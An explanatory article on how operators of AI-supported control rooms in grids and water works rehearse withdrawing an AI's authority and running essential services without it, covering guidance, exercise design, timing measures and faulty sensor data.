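# Degraded-Mode Exercises for AI-Supported Control Rooms

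## What AI-supported control rooms, degraded modes and exercises are

A degraded-mode exercise is a rehearsal in which control-room staff keep an essential service going while some of their data, tools, communication links or colleagues are missing. Electricity companies, air traffic services, water suppliers and industrial plants depend on control rooms, and staff in some of them now work with artificial intelligence (AI). The AI mostly gives advice, but in a few places it adjusts equipment directly.

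Every control room eventually loses a sensor or a phone line, and a well-run one has a degraded mode ready, which is a planned way of running the service with something missing. A degraded mode may reduce the service as far as a minimum service level, the least output that managers have agreed in advance to count as keeping the service going. Control rooms had degraded modes before they had AI, but AI can become unavailable too. It can also fail while still running, because a model that receives bad data will often keep producing answers. Exercise staff therefore introduce disturbances, called injects, that spoil or delay the AI's data or cut its network. They then watch whether people notice, how they take away the AI's powers and whether the service continues.

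### The parts of a control room

When heavy rain muddies the river that supplies a water treatment works, a sensor at the intake detects a rise in turbidity, the cloudiness of the water. Telemetry, the automatic transmission of readings over a distance, carries the figure to the supervisory control and data acquisition system (SCADA), the software that gathers readings from the whole site and sends commands back. The operator sees the figure, its trend and perhaps an alarm on a display. She decides that the works needs more coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and sink, and types in a higher dose. This dose is a set-point, or target value. A local controller, a small computer near the pump, uses fixed rules to keep the pump at that value.

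Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT). The US standards institute NIST applies the term to programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment (*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, 2023).

In a power grid, the same chain is spread over a country and includes people. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, describe how operators at TenneT, the Dutch high-voltage grid company, give switching directions by telephone and organise the work with colleagues in substations and at other companies. An operator can talk to only a limited number of them at once. An exercise without telephone calls omits a good part of the operator's job.

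Safety trips act independently of the operator and the AI. In a chemical plant, a safety instrumented system, which the OT Security Notes (2026) describe as equipment for emergency shutdown, stops the process when a reading crosses a hard limit. Grids have automatic protection too. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes an overloaded power line, where operators have to act before the heated metal expands so far that the line disconnects automatically. A trip prevents damage by taking something out of service, so in an exercise that tests whether service continues, it can count as a failure even when the protection worked perfectly.

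### Where AI enters

AI can be used at almost any point along the chain. It can forecast demand before the operator looks at the display, or sort a flood of alarms so that the important ones stand out. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm tool of this kind that runs its model on the premises. Later in the chain, AI can propose an action or, at the very end, write the set-point itself. The useful distinction is between advisory AI, which recommends actions to an operator, and controlling AI, which carries them out.

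TenneT's GridOptions advises operators, who make every decision and carry out every switching action. It looks up to 24 hours ahead for congestion, meaning lines loaded beyond their limits, and shows several ways to relieve it, with evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room, while Viebahn and colleagues, some of whom work at TenneT, call it one of the first. Its user group was eight senior operators. NESO, Great Britain's system operator, found that tools for rearranging grid connections were partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators, but rated the technology as immature.

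California's grid operator uses advisory AI for a different problem, checking requests to take power stations and lines out of service for maintenance. In 2025, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described a prototype in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* and promised that operators would keep the final decision. Khuhro, who works for the supplier, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026) that the tool was in production by 2026. Each night it checks more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and human reviewers go through the results in the morning.

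Switzerland has gone further. A grid stays at its frequency of 50 hertz only while generation matches consumption, and the national grid company, Swissgrid, corrects mismatches by buying extra power, or reductions in power, at short notice. Swissgrid (2026) reports that between January and May 2025 it turned a decision-support tool for these purchases into an autopilot that works out what the grid needs and activates it without waiting for a person. Operators regularly check the results. The project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, adds that the normal practice is to use the manually activated reserve first and keep the automatic reserve for critical situations.

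K-water, South Korea's state water company, uses controlling AI for the task in the muddy-river example. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes how sensors feed SCADA and how models trained on about three years of data produce the control values. According to Shin's *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (2025), the models analyse fresh data every one to five minutes, and the system then sets valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules across eight treatment processes. For coagulant, it first assigns the incoming water to one of ten types and then predicts the dose. Shin puts the number of plants at 43. One of them, Hwaseong, can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government recorded 25 employees there, working two shifts in teams of four, with minimal human involvement in the dosing.

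All of these descriptions come from companies that built, bought or sold the systems, and several are plainly promotional. They are good evidence that the AI is there and of what it may do, but poor evidence of what happens when it fails. Swissgrid calls the same system both "productive" and a "pilot application", and neither its accounts nor Shin's slides explain how staff would take the function back. Not every control room has adopted AI this quickly. Mussi and colleagues report that air traffic supervisors still decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace without an integrated decision-support system.

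### From advice to autonomous action

Authority means what the AI may do or decide without a person's agreement. It has several levels, and the way to return to a lower level differs at each one.

| What the AI may do | Example | What remains after staff withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Inform: forecast, sort alarms | The alarm tool that Choi presents | The unsorted alarm list and the ordinary forecasts |
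| Recommend an action | GridOptions; the Californian maintenance tool | Operators look for solutions themselves, with conventional simulations |
| Act once a person approves | Joint rescheduling of trains, a mode that Mussi and colleagues say railways are exploring | Operators draw up the plan and issue the commands |
| Act alone while a person supervises | Swissgrid's autopilot; K-water's dosing | Conventional automation holds the set-points; people choose them |

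An AI that only informs or recommends has no control authority, so staff can switch it off and carry on, provided they still know how to do the work. But its advice may continue to affect operations. GridOptions covers up to a day ahead, so a plan that an operator based on a faulty forecast in the morning could still be in the schedule that evening, after staff had switched the tool off. An exercise for advisory AI needs to check planned actions based on the tool's earlier advice as well as what it currently displays.

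Withdrawing authority from a controlling AI means either limiting it to advice or switching it off. If staff at a water works switch off AI dosing and the local controller holds the last set-point, the pump keeps delivering the same dose, which is fine until the river's water quality changes. Someone then has to choose the doses. At K-water, this return to manual would mean going back to laboratory tests, reference tables and experience. Shin says that operators working this way take more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality. He uses the figure to argue for the AI, so it may be pessimistic, but it roughly describes what the plant would fall back to.

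"Manual" can mean an operator typing set-points into SCADA or a technician adjusting the valve on site. If SCADA has failed along with the AI, only the second is available, and a team of four will not reach many valves. The exercise plan has to specify which one the exercise will test.

Reducing the AI to advice keeps some of its benefit, but Swissgrid's experience is a reason for caution. Before the autopilot, the same software gave recommendations, and operators hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. The company brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Staff who found the advisory version too slow on an ordinary day are unlikely to welcome it during a fault. They might do better to go straight to the procedures they used before, though only a rehearsal would show whether that is true.

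### Four formats

The *Continuum of Exercises* from FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, ranks exercises by the commitment they require. It starts with seminars, workshops, tabletops and games, in which people talk, and goes up to drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises, in which they act. Four formats matter most for an AI-supported control room, and they differ in how much of the situation is real.

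The cheapest kind of exercise is a tabletop discussion. A facilitator describes a scenario, such as the AI making an odd recommendation while the vendor is not answering the phone, and the participants talk through what they would do. This can establish whether a plan exists, whether people agree on who may switch the AI off, and whether anybody knows where the switch is. It cannot measure how fast people would act, because any time a participant gives, such as two minutes to switch the AI off, is only an estimate.

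In a simulator exercise, operators sit at realistic displays while a computer model of the plant responds to what they do. Exercise staff can time each step, count errors and track how the process drifts. They can also use injects that would be too dangerous in a real plant and repeat an identical fault with different crews. The closest equivalent in emergency management is the functional exercise, which the State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types* describes as running in real time, with controllers following a scripted list of events and the movement of people and equipment usually simulated. The main weakness of simulator exercises is that the simulator may not match the plant. If it contains an older version of the AI, or gives the AI cleaner data than the plant does, the recorded times are for a different system from the one the operators use at work.

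Who takes part in an exercise matters as much. The SANS Institute, a training company, describes Locked Shields, a cyber-defence exercise in Tallinn in which teams have to keep power systems running through a successful attack. Most participants are cyber defenders and intelligence analysts with no daily experience of industrial control. The exercise is excellent practice for them, but their performance is a weak guide to how a shift of grid operators would do.

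In a drill with real staff and communications, a shift works at its usual desks with the telephones and approval rules it would use in a real incident, but does not operate the plant. (Emergency planners often use "drill" more narrowly. For CalHospitalPrepare, a drill usually tests a single operation within a single organisation.) This format can show how long calls and approvals take, whether substation staff answer, and whether there are enough people to do the AI's work by hand. It cannot show how the plant would have responded, because nobody sends the final command.

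Live disconnection means switching off the AI, or cutting its network, while the plant runs. It is the only format that directly tests whether the service continues, and the most likely to expose a dependence that nobody had listed, such as a schedule that takes its figures from the AI. Managers also have more reason to make this format easier than any other. They will sensibly choose a quiet hour and bring in extra staff, and they will not feed false readings to equipment that serves customers. A good result therefore shows that the service survives the AI being switched off or disconnected in easy conditions. Busy periods, normal staffing and false readings have to be tested in a simulator.

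### The guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the fullest official statement on fallback from AI in these settings. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre. It is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, mostly leaving out conventional fixed-rule automation.

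To prepare for withdrawing the AI, the agencies ask owners to set thresholds at which the plant defaults to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. Any process that uses AI should have a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual operation. Safety and incident-response procedures should cover how the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. Owners should also list the components that rely on the AI, and vendor contracts should specify when AI features can be turned off and give the operator control over doing so.

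The agencies are less specific about manual skill. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and they recommend training that maintains "operational competencies alongside AI systems". One example is teaching staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. The agencies do not say how often staff should run the plant without the AI.

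The agencies also set no time limit for detecting a fault, falling back to non-AI systems or bringing in a replacement. When they discuss the risk that an AI will be too slow for the process it controls, they note that timing requirements vary significantly by sector. That is a fair reason not to set a single limit, but it does not explain why they didn't ask each owner to set one. Without a limit, a fallback that takes an hour would comply with the text, though in some processes that would be far too long.

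The guidance, which is entirely voluntary, also does not call for drills in which staff work without the AI. The agencies call for extensive testing of the AI itself, first on test equipment and later on realistic non-production systems, and for attempts to attack it. NSA (2025), a press summary of the document, reduces the fallback advice to a line about fail-safe mechanisms.

The agencies are wary of AI control in general and advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Swissgrid and K-water run their systems in roughly the way this advice would restrict. Neither Switzerland nor South Korea is among the seven countries whose agencies signed the document.

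### Exercises that remove the AI

There is no known public account of an exercise that removes the AI from a working control room and measures the effects. Utilities may well run such exercises without publishing the results.

The exercises that do have AI in the title were useful, but nobody taking part had to run a plant. CISA held the US government's first AI tabletop exercise with industry on 13 June 2024. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) records that it lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 experts. In a second tabletop, AI companies and infrastructure firms tried out a draft playbook. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, both concentrated on how companies and governments share information and work together after an AI security incident.

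The study of GridOptions comes closer in one respect, since it took place in a real control room with the people who use the tool. All eight operators worked through 11 small tasks in calm conditions, one operator per session, and none failed, though some needed help. Three of them rated their workload, which averaged zero on a scale of 0 to 100. The study measured how well people work with the tool when it works properly. Viebahn and colleagues point out that the test never gave operators a poor suggestion from the AI, and they leave both that and recovery from mistakes to later research.

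In August 2026, *GRAINS Workshop 2026 Guiding Questions* (2026), from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, still asked practitioners whether they had a mechanism to detect an AI failure in real time, and to isolate the AI, remove it or recover from the failure without shutting down operations. It also asked how much of the response depends on a person being in the right place at the right time. The list of questions doesn't measure how prepared the participants were, and some may have had good answers.

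## How an exercise is built and timed

Planners have no published example of an exercise that rehearses the withdrawal of an AI, so they have to adapt older methods. Emergency managers have long-established ways of scripting and staffing exercises, and nuclear engineers have a method for deciding whether operators can act in time. These methods transfer well to control rooms that use AI, but the numbers that come with them do not, because nobody collected them in such a room.

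The example here is an invented grid company. Its controlling AI adjusts the output of several wind farms every few minutes to keep the flow on one busy power line below its limit, so the line does not overheat and disconnect. The company runs its exercise in a simulator.

### Service, inventory and baseline

The planners start with the company's essential service, which is supplying electricity to the towns at the end of the line, and consider the AI later. The minimum service level might be that every customer stays connected, even if the company has to halve its wind output and buy more expensive power elsewhere. The company installed the AI partly to save money, so running without it will cost more, and managers should agree beforehand that the extra cost does not count as failure.

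They then turn this level into an objective. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the standard US manual for exercise planners, recommends measurable objectives with a time limit. Its example is a city whose staff must issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification. The grid company's objective is for the shift to take control away from the AI and bring the flow back below the limit within 25 minutes, with every customer still connected. The company counts from the start of the fault, rather than from a notification, because an AI working from bad data may give no warning.

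Planners next list what the AI contributes. The inventory that CISA and its partner agencies recommend is a good start, but an exercise also needs the names of the people who use the output. If the maintenance desk relies on the AI's flow forecast, for example, switching the AI off disrupts that desk as well as the control room. Planners should also check that the fallback works without the AI. A manual procedure that begins with the AI's last forecast would fail this check. *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, a standard from the North American grid body NERC, already sets a similar rule for grid companies, requiring that a primary control centre and its backup not depend on each other.

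Before introducing a fault, the planners record two baselines. The first covers an ordinary period with the AI working normally, and records the usual flows and alarms and how often operators override the AI. The second covers a calm period without the AI. Without this second baseline, if the shift struggles during the exercise, the planners cannot tell whether the fault was hard or the operators had never done the job by hand.

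A baseline also helps staff recognise a fault. CISA and its partners advise owners to establish a "known good state", or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore a system from backup. Participants in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, a discussion of the 2022 attack on Ukraine's power grid, recommended baselining and continuous monitoring of sensor health. They were worried about attackers who blend in with normal operations, but a sensor that has stopped updating can also appear normal.

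### A schedule of worsening injects

Exercise planners write injects into a master scenario events list, a timetable for the exercise staff that players do not see. In the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, each entry has a scenario time, sender, recipient, message, expected response and the objective it serves. The list also contains contingency injects, which staff use only if the players have not done what the planners expected.

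CISA (2024) publishes an editable tabletop exercise package for industrial control systems. The exercise takes three hours, including two one-hour discussions and a 20-minute review at the end. Its scenario covers 26 days and opens with a warning about hackers. By day 23, customers are reporting disruptions and technicians notice "lagging and distorted data inputs". A day later, automatic fail-safes shut down operations and the technicians cannot get into the controls. Players then discuss who authorises alternative procedures and how long staff could keep them going.

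These are the right questions for an AI-supported control room, but the scenario contains no AI. The simplest adaptation is to have an AI read the distorted data on day 23 and keep acting on it. The pace would also have to change. A scenario that unfolds over days suits a discussion of a cyberattack, but an AI that updates every few minutes can do damage within hours. The grid company's schedule therefore covers less than an hour and a half.

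| Time | Inject | Expected action | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | None; the AI works normally | Leave the AI in control | Count withdrawals of a healthy AI |
| 09:45 | The AI makes an unusual but correct cut in wind output | Check the weather data and leave the AI in control | Count withdrawals under mild suspicion |
| 10:00 | The line's flow reading freezes at a low value, and the AI raises wind output | Withdraw the AI's control and reduce the flow by hand | Measure withdrawal and recovery time |
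| 10:15, if nobody has reacted | A substation engineer telephones to report a high flow | The same as at 10:00 | See whether staff can act after a prompt |
| 10:40 | The AI's supplier calls to say the problem is fixed, though the reading is still frozen | Keep the AI out of control | Catch premature restoration |
| 10:50 | The data link to a substation fails | Get the readings by telephone | See whether manual operation survives a second loss |

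The order matters because if the network failed first, everyone would switch to manual at once and the planners would learn nothing about detection. The fault also has to reach the AI and the operators' displays by the normal route. If an exercise controller announces that a reading has frozen, the operators no longer have to detect it themselves.

Contingency injects keep an exercise from stalling, but they distort the timing data. If the shift reacts only after the substation call at 10:15, the planners should record that the shift did not detect the fault unaided and keep that run separate from the others. When players act earlier than planned, FEMA advises noting the time and letting play continue.

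### Staff and abort rules

One controller releases the injects. In a handbook for exercise staff, CISA (2024) separates two other jobs. Simulators play people and organisations that are not taking part, here the supplier and the substation engineer, while evaluators record what the players do against targets and critical tasks. The people who write the schedule should stay out of the shift, but they need help from people who know the plant. In *OT Tabletop Exercises*, a short training note, Niedermaier (2026) warns against leaving such exercises to IT security staff, who may not understand how disconnecting a control system affects the process.

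The duty manager, who has to approve the AI's withdrawal, should play himself and take the call wherever he normally would. If a role-player answers on the first ring and agrees, the exercise won't measure how long it takes to reach the manager and get approval. One observer should sit near the operators and another with the manager. FEMA allows one person to act as both controller and evaluator when staff are short. This is reasonable in a discussion but less so in a timed exercise, because a controller who has just frozen a reading may mistake any frown from an operator for the moment of detection.

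Abort rules specify when the exercise stops, who may stop it and what happens next. A simulator exercise needs little more than an agreed stop phrase and a rule that every telephone call begins with the word "exercise". A live disconnection would need strict stopping conditions, such as a real alarm elsewhere on the grid or a flow above 90 per cent of the line's limit. FEMA recommends a separate safety controller when the exercise could be dangerous.

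The planners also have to decide what happens when the exercise stops. After half an hour without good data, the AI may be the worst available controller, so a fixed low cap on wind output would be safer than giving control back to it. Afterwards, someone should remove the false readings from any stored data that the AI also uses. CISA and its partners recommend updating models with new plant data, and a company that does so could otherwise train its AI on the false readings.

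### From logs to a timeline

Players usually review the exercise immediately afterwards in a short meeting that American planners call a hotwash. The meeting is useful for finding out what confused people, but not for establishing when things happened, because someone who has spent half an hour handling an overload is unlikely to remember the minute they became suspicious. The exercise staff should save the logs and build the timeline before the meeting, then ask the players to explain the gaps.

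Withdrawal time is the sum of four intervals, and recovery time adds a fifth:

withdrawal time = detection + diagnosis + approval + execution

recovery time = withdrawal time + stabilisation

Each interval starts when the previous one ends, so the planners need six timestamps. They get the start of the fault, 10:00, from the controller's log and a copy of the AI's input data, and the other five from different sources.

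| Interval | It ends when | Evidence | Exercise (minutes) | With faster approval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An operator first shows that something seems wrong | Observer's note, voice recording | 6 | 6 |
| Diagnosis | The operator decides that the AI should lose control and asks for approval | Call recording, observer's note | 5 | 5 |
| Approval | The duty manager agrees | Call recording, second observer | 7 | 1 |
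| Execution | The AI can no longer change any output | SCADA and AI logs | 1 | 1 |
| **Withdrawal time** | | | **19** | **13** |
| Stabilisation | The flow drops below the limit and stays there | Process data | 8 | 8 |
| **Recovery time** | | | **27** | **21** |

Detection is the hardest stage to time. An alarm does not prove that anybody noticed the problem, and even an acknowledgment may not, because operators can acknowledge alarms out of habit. Observers have to rely on a remark, or on an action such as opening the graph of the line's flow, so a quiet operator will look slower than a talkative one. Diagnosis is easier to time if the planners only require the operator to recognize that the AI should not be acting on the reading, without knowing why the reading is wrong.

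Execution ends when the AI loses its authority. This may be later than when somebody presses the button, because a command already in the queue can still go out. CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine account. If the AI shares an account with the operators, nobody can tell from the log who made the last change. Stabilisation also needs a rule, such as ten minutes below the limit, with the first of those minutes counted as the time of stabilisation. Otherwise a brief dip below the limit would stop the clock.

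The timestamps in these records come from separate clocks. If the SCADA and telephone recorder clocks differ by a minute, the measured execution interval in the example could double or fall to zero, so staff should synchronise the clocks before the exercise.

On real shifts, the steps in the formula can also overlap. If an operator rings the manager while still diagnosing the problem, the approval interval will look short because part of it ran during diagnosis, but the total will still be correct. With an advisory AI, there may be no change of mode to log. The planners could then mark execution as finished when the shift leader has told everyone to disregard the tool and staff have cancelled any planned actions based on its bad advice.

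### Recovery time and time available

The grid company has 25 minutes to recover and takes 27. If approval took one minute instead of seven, recovery would take 21 minutes without the operators having to notice, think or act any faster. The company could save those six minutes by letting operators switch the AI off first and inform the manager immediately afterwards, but it would lose a second opinion that might stop them from wrongly switching it off.

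The 25 minutes come from an engineering calculation of how quickly the line heats up if nobody corrects the flow. In the exercise, the operators began reducing the flow at 10:19. This slowed the heating, so the simulated line might well have survived past 10:25, and the company will be tempted to call that a pass.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, addressed the same temptation in its 2007 guidance on what nuclear plant staff must do by hand after a fire. If a cautious calculation leaves too little time, the plant may argue that staff have longer, but it must show how each cautious assumption shortened the estimate and, in difficult cases, redo the calculation. The plant can also change the task, for example by using more people or by keeping equipment where they will need it.

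The rest of the NRC's method carries over almost directly. Engineers estimate the time available. A crew then demonstrates the job, from diagnosis to confirming that the action worked, under conditions as realistic as the plant can manage, and the engineers compare the crew's time with their estimate. Finishing just within the available time shows only that the job is feasible. To show that it is reliable, the plant needs extra time for whatever the demonstration left out, such as a locked door, a stiff valve or a faulty radio, and for differences between crews, since often only one crew performs the demonstration.

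How much extra time to allow is a matter of judgement. An appendix to the guidance describes one attempt at an estimate, which suggested doubling the demonstrated time. The NRC offers this as an illustration of the reasoning and explicitly declines to make it a rule. Under doubling, the grid company would need 42 minutes for its 21-minute recovery, but it has only 25. The factor reflects smoke, breathing apparatus and walks through a burning plant, so there is no reason to apply it to a room where operators sit at screens. But AI faults have their own uncertainties, such as a false reading that is more convincing than a frozen one, and no margin has been published for them. The company should at least write down what it expects its four spare minutes to cover.

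These methods rarely treat approval as a separate step. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* divides the time into waiting for a cue, diagnosis and action, and the NRC's comparison likewise uses diagnosis and execution. If the grid company counted approval as part of diagnosis, it would not see the seven minutes spent on approval, which are the easiest to save.

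The measured times also go out of date. ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers tracking time limits as well as calculating and validating them. Planners have more reason to keep checking the times when a control room uses AI, because a software update can change how a fault looks to the operators or where the off switch is.

In one case, regulators already require ordinary utilities to run timed tests. *Loss of Control Center Functionality* requires grid operators to simulate the loss of their main control centre every year, document how long they take to get the backup fully working, and then run on it for at least two continuous hours. Their plans must specify who decides to switch to the backup and allow no more than two hours for the switch. In the British Columbia version, in force since October 2020, a test that omits the transition time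 is a violation at the second-highest of four severity levels.

The NERC test shows that such a duty is practical. It is less useful as a guide to handling AI faults, because almost anyone would notice the loss of an entire control centre. Detection and diagnosis take up 11 of the grid company's 27 minutes but would take almost no time in the NERC test, so a company could pass that test every year and still be slow to notice a misbehaving AI.

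### Why speed alone is a bad score

An operator who switches the AI off whenever the screen flickers will have a very short withdrawal time. Exercises encourage this habit because the players know that something is about to go wrong. If managers also praise the fastest shift, operators will soon learn to switch off an AI that is working properly. Three other measures guard against this.

An unnecessary withdrawal is when staff take authority away from an AI that is working properly. To count these, planners need runs without any fault, including some in which the AI does something odd for a good reason. Such runs look like a waste of simulator time and are easy to cut from the budget. In its tabletop package, CISA promises players that there are no trick questions, which helps them speak freely in a discussion, but a timed series should include some runs in which the correct response is to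 do nothing.

CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime, and advise owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. Suppose, for example, that the AI goes wrong in 10 shifts out of 1,000. A crew catches nine of the ten faults, but also withdraws the AI in 5 per cent of the 990 shifts when it is working properly. The crew will then withdraw the AI about 59 times, about 50 of them by mistake. An exercise with a fault in every run would show that the crew catches 90 per cent of faults, but not how often it withdraws the AI by mistake.

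Service lost through withdrawal is what customers or the company go without because the AI is off. The grid company could measure it in megawatt-hours of wind power turned away, and separately in customers disconnected. In a simulator, the planners can replay the same hour with a healthy AI and subtract its losses from those in the exercise. The whole difference is waste if the withdrawal was unnecessary. If it was necessary, the planners should also replay the hour with the faulty AI left in control, since losing some wind power is acceptable if it prevented the loss of the line.

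Premature restoration means returning authority to the AI while the fault remains, or before anyone has checked that it is gone. This mistake doesn't affect the recovery time, which is measured only up to a point before the handback. In the example, the line was safe at 10:27. If the shift believes the supplier at 10:40 and hands back control, the AI will start overloading the line again, but the recorded recovery time will still be 27 minutes. The planners should also record how long the AI held authority while the fault was present, including any second period.

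The results should appear side by side, not as one score, because in a combined score, great speed could offset any number of bad decisions. The company should decide how many unnecessary withdrawals are acceptable before it sees the results, based on the consequences of each one. Where manual operation has few drawbacks and the AI can do serious harm, the company may prefer a crew that withdraws the AI fairly readily, even if some withdrawals are unnecessary.

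### Triggers, a time target and a staged return

Clear rules about when to switch the AI off should reduce both hesitation and overreaction. An essay by an individual on an online forum proposes such rules for petrochemical plants. It has no official standing, but it is more specific about who does what than the official guidance is.

The essay describes three kinds of trigger for reducing the AI to advice or switching it off. Some concern the health of the AI, such as lost or corrupted inputs, or a process that begins to oscillate after the AI changes something. Others concern safety, such as a pressure approaching the point of automatic shutdown or a confirmed leak. The rest depend on human judgement, when operators see a conflict between the AI's recommendations and what is in front of them, or security staff suspect that somebody has tampered with the AI. Staff act immediately if any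 trigger occurs, and console operators may do so without waiting for a specialist team. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off, and security staff investigate but cannot veto an urgent safety decision.

For the grid company, this would cut most of the seven minutes spent on approval. It might also lead to more unnecessary withdrawals, particularly through the judgement trigger, which is necessarily vague. The paper suggests measuring the time to safe manual control, error rates without the AI and the share of staff who have taken part in drills. None of these would show how often staff switched off a healthy AI, so a plant that adopted the triggers would need to track that too.

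The target is for a unit to be demonstrably stable without AI, and within its prescribed limits, in a set time, such as 30 minutes. The target does not specify when the 30 minutes begin, which makes a large difference. The grid company's operators needed eight minutes after the AI lost control, but 27 from the start of the fault. If the time were counted from the fault, they would meet a 30-minute target but exceed the line's 25-minute limit. The target has to be based on the time available in each process.

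The AI comes back in stages. Staff first find the root cause, validate the data and the models, and put the restoration through formal change control, the plant's usual procedure for approving modifications. The AI then only gives advice, while people run the unit and compare its recommendations with their own decisions. It regains control only after this trial. In the grid exercise, the supplier's call at 10:40 would meet none of these conditions, so the operators would have a straightforward reason to refuse.

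The proposal's example is a high-pressure distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. After helping to run the column for three years, an AI begins to recommend more aggressive operation, and the column starts to oscillate. The participants expect to stabilise it by hand in 15 to 30 minutes but discover that it could take considerably longer. The exercise is explicitly hypothetical, so the delay is a guess about what a real crew would find.

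## Missing, stale and delayed data

In the grid company's exercise, a flow reading froze at a low value and the shift took six minutes to notice. Readings can also vanish, drift from the true value or arrive late, and each fault looks different to the AI and to the operators. A check that catches one fault may miss the others, so planners need to test each fault separately.

Evidence on these faults comes from how telemetry works, simulations of grid AI, and the 2003 North American blackout, when operators lost their alarms without knowing it.

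### Four faults in a reading

When a reading is missing, perhaps because a sensor has lost power, the AI should receive a blank. Many models cannot handle blanks, so other software usually fills the gap first. The simplest method is to repeat the last value received. *CALF* (2026), a paper on AI control over unreliable networks, describes the same practice for commands, where equipment keeps carrying out the previous command if a new one goes missing. A better method is to estimate the missing value. Grid companies have long used state estimators, which combine the available measurements with a model of the network to calculate voltages and flows, including unmeasured ones.

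A good estimate hides the loss of a measurement. If the display draws estimates and measurements in the same colour, the operator sees an unbroken line, and the AI's input looks complete. Software can prevent this by labelling each number as measured, held or estimated, provided the label also appears on the operator's screen.

Estimated data can still be much better than none. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents in a simplified simulator based on a grid with 36 substations. They then tested the trained agents, without further training, on the same scenarios with three versions of the demand data: a plain forecast, a forecast that a filter had corrected with noisy measurements, and the true values. The agents did better with the corrected forecast than with the plain one, and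 the advantage grew when demand was more uncertain than it had been in training. But if new measurements stop arriving, the filter has only its forecast left, and its output may look as smooth as before. An exercise should therefore cut the measurements that feed the estimator as well as those that go straight to the AI.

A frozen reading is harder to spot than a missing one because it was once correct. The sensor may have stuck, or a program may have stopped and left its last result in memory. The AI acts as if the line's flow were steady, and the operator sees a flat trend, which looks normal during a quiet period. If an estimator blends the frozen value with fresh ones from nearby sensors, the resulting estimate may even move again, but by too little.

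Drift develops more slowly. Dirt on a turbidity sensor, for instance, might make it read a little higher each day. The AI still receives fresh, plausible values with correct timestamps. If the owner retrains it on recent plant data, it may learn to treat the error as normal. An estimator can spread the error by adjusting good readings to agree with the bad one. The operator sees nothing unusual until a laboratory sample or another sensor disagrees.

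A delayed reading was correct when the sensor took it, so the AI receives accurate but old data, and the operator sees a trend that moves normally but is a few minutes behind. Software can predict the present value from the late one, which works best when the delay is constant and known. If the delay suddenly doubles, the software corrects for too short a delay and makes the data look more current than they are.

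| Fault | Check that should raise the alarm | How the check can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Value vanishes | Heartbeat: a regular signal that shows a device or program is running | The transmitter still works, but the sensor behind it is dead |
| Value freezes | Rate of change, with a minimum as well as a maximum | The true value is steady too, or an estimator adds small movements |
| Value drifts | Range: the highest and lowest believable values | The error does harm long before the reading leaves the range |
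| Value arrives late | Timestamp age: the time since the sensor took the reading | Software along the way replaces the original timestamp with the time of arrival |

Some systems record a missing value as zero. A range check would catch this for the grid's frequency, but not for the flow on a power line, which can plausibly be zero. Drift is the hardest fault to detect because each step is too small to trigger either a range check or a rate-of-change check. Regular calibration will probably find more drifting sensors than any alarm based on a single reading.

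### What a delay costs

When a quantity changes steadily, the error in an old reading equals the rate of change multiplied by the reading's age. If the flow on a line rises by 4 MW a minute, a reading that is five minutes old understates it by 20 MW. If that line has a limit of 500 MW and is carrying 490 MW, the operators and the AI both receive a reading of 470 MW, so the line appears to have 30 MW to spare when it has only 10 MW.

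The delay also reduces the time left to act. At this rate the line will reach its limit in two and a half minutes, but the old reading suggests seven and a half. Mussi and colleagues describe a "Last Time To Decide", which they calculate by subtracting the time an action needs from the deadline. If the wind farms need three minutes to reduce their output, the last time to decide passed half a minute ago, but based on the old reading the operator still has four and a half minutes to decide.

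Planners can use the same arithmetic to set the alarm on timestamp age. If the company can tolerate an error of 8 MW and the flow can rise by 4 MW a minute, a reading is too old after two minutes. They should use the fastest rise they consider plausible, since an alarm based on the average would sound too late on a gusty day.

A delay in a control loop can make the controlled value swing back and forth, which is worse than an out-of-date number alone. The controller measures a value, adjusts the equipment and measures again. If the measurement arrives late, the controller keeps correcting an error that has already gone. Similarly, someone in a shower who keeps turning the tap because the hot water has not come through yet will make the temperature swing between too hot and too cold.

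Engineers calculate how much delay the loop can tolerate from its crossover frequency and phase margin. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which an oscillation returns from one trip round the loop at its original size. At this frequency, the timing of the correction determines whether it cancels the oscillation or feeds it. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate at this frequency before the correction starts to feed the oscillation, expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees to a full cycle.

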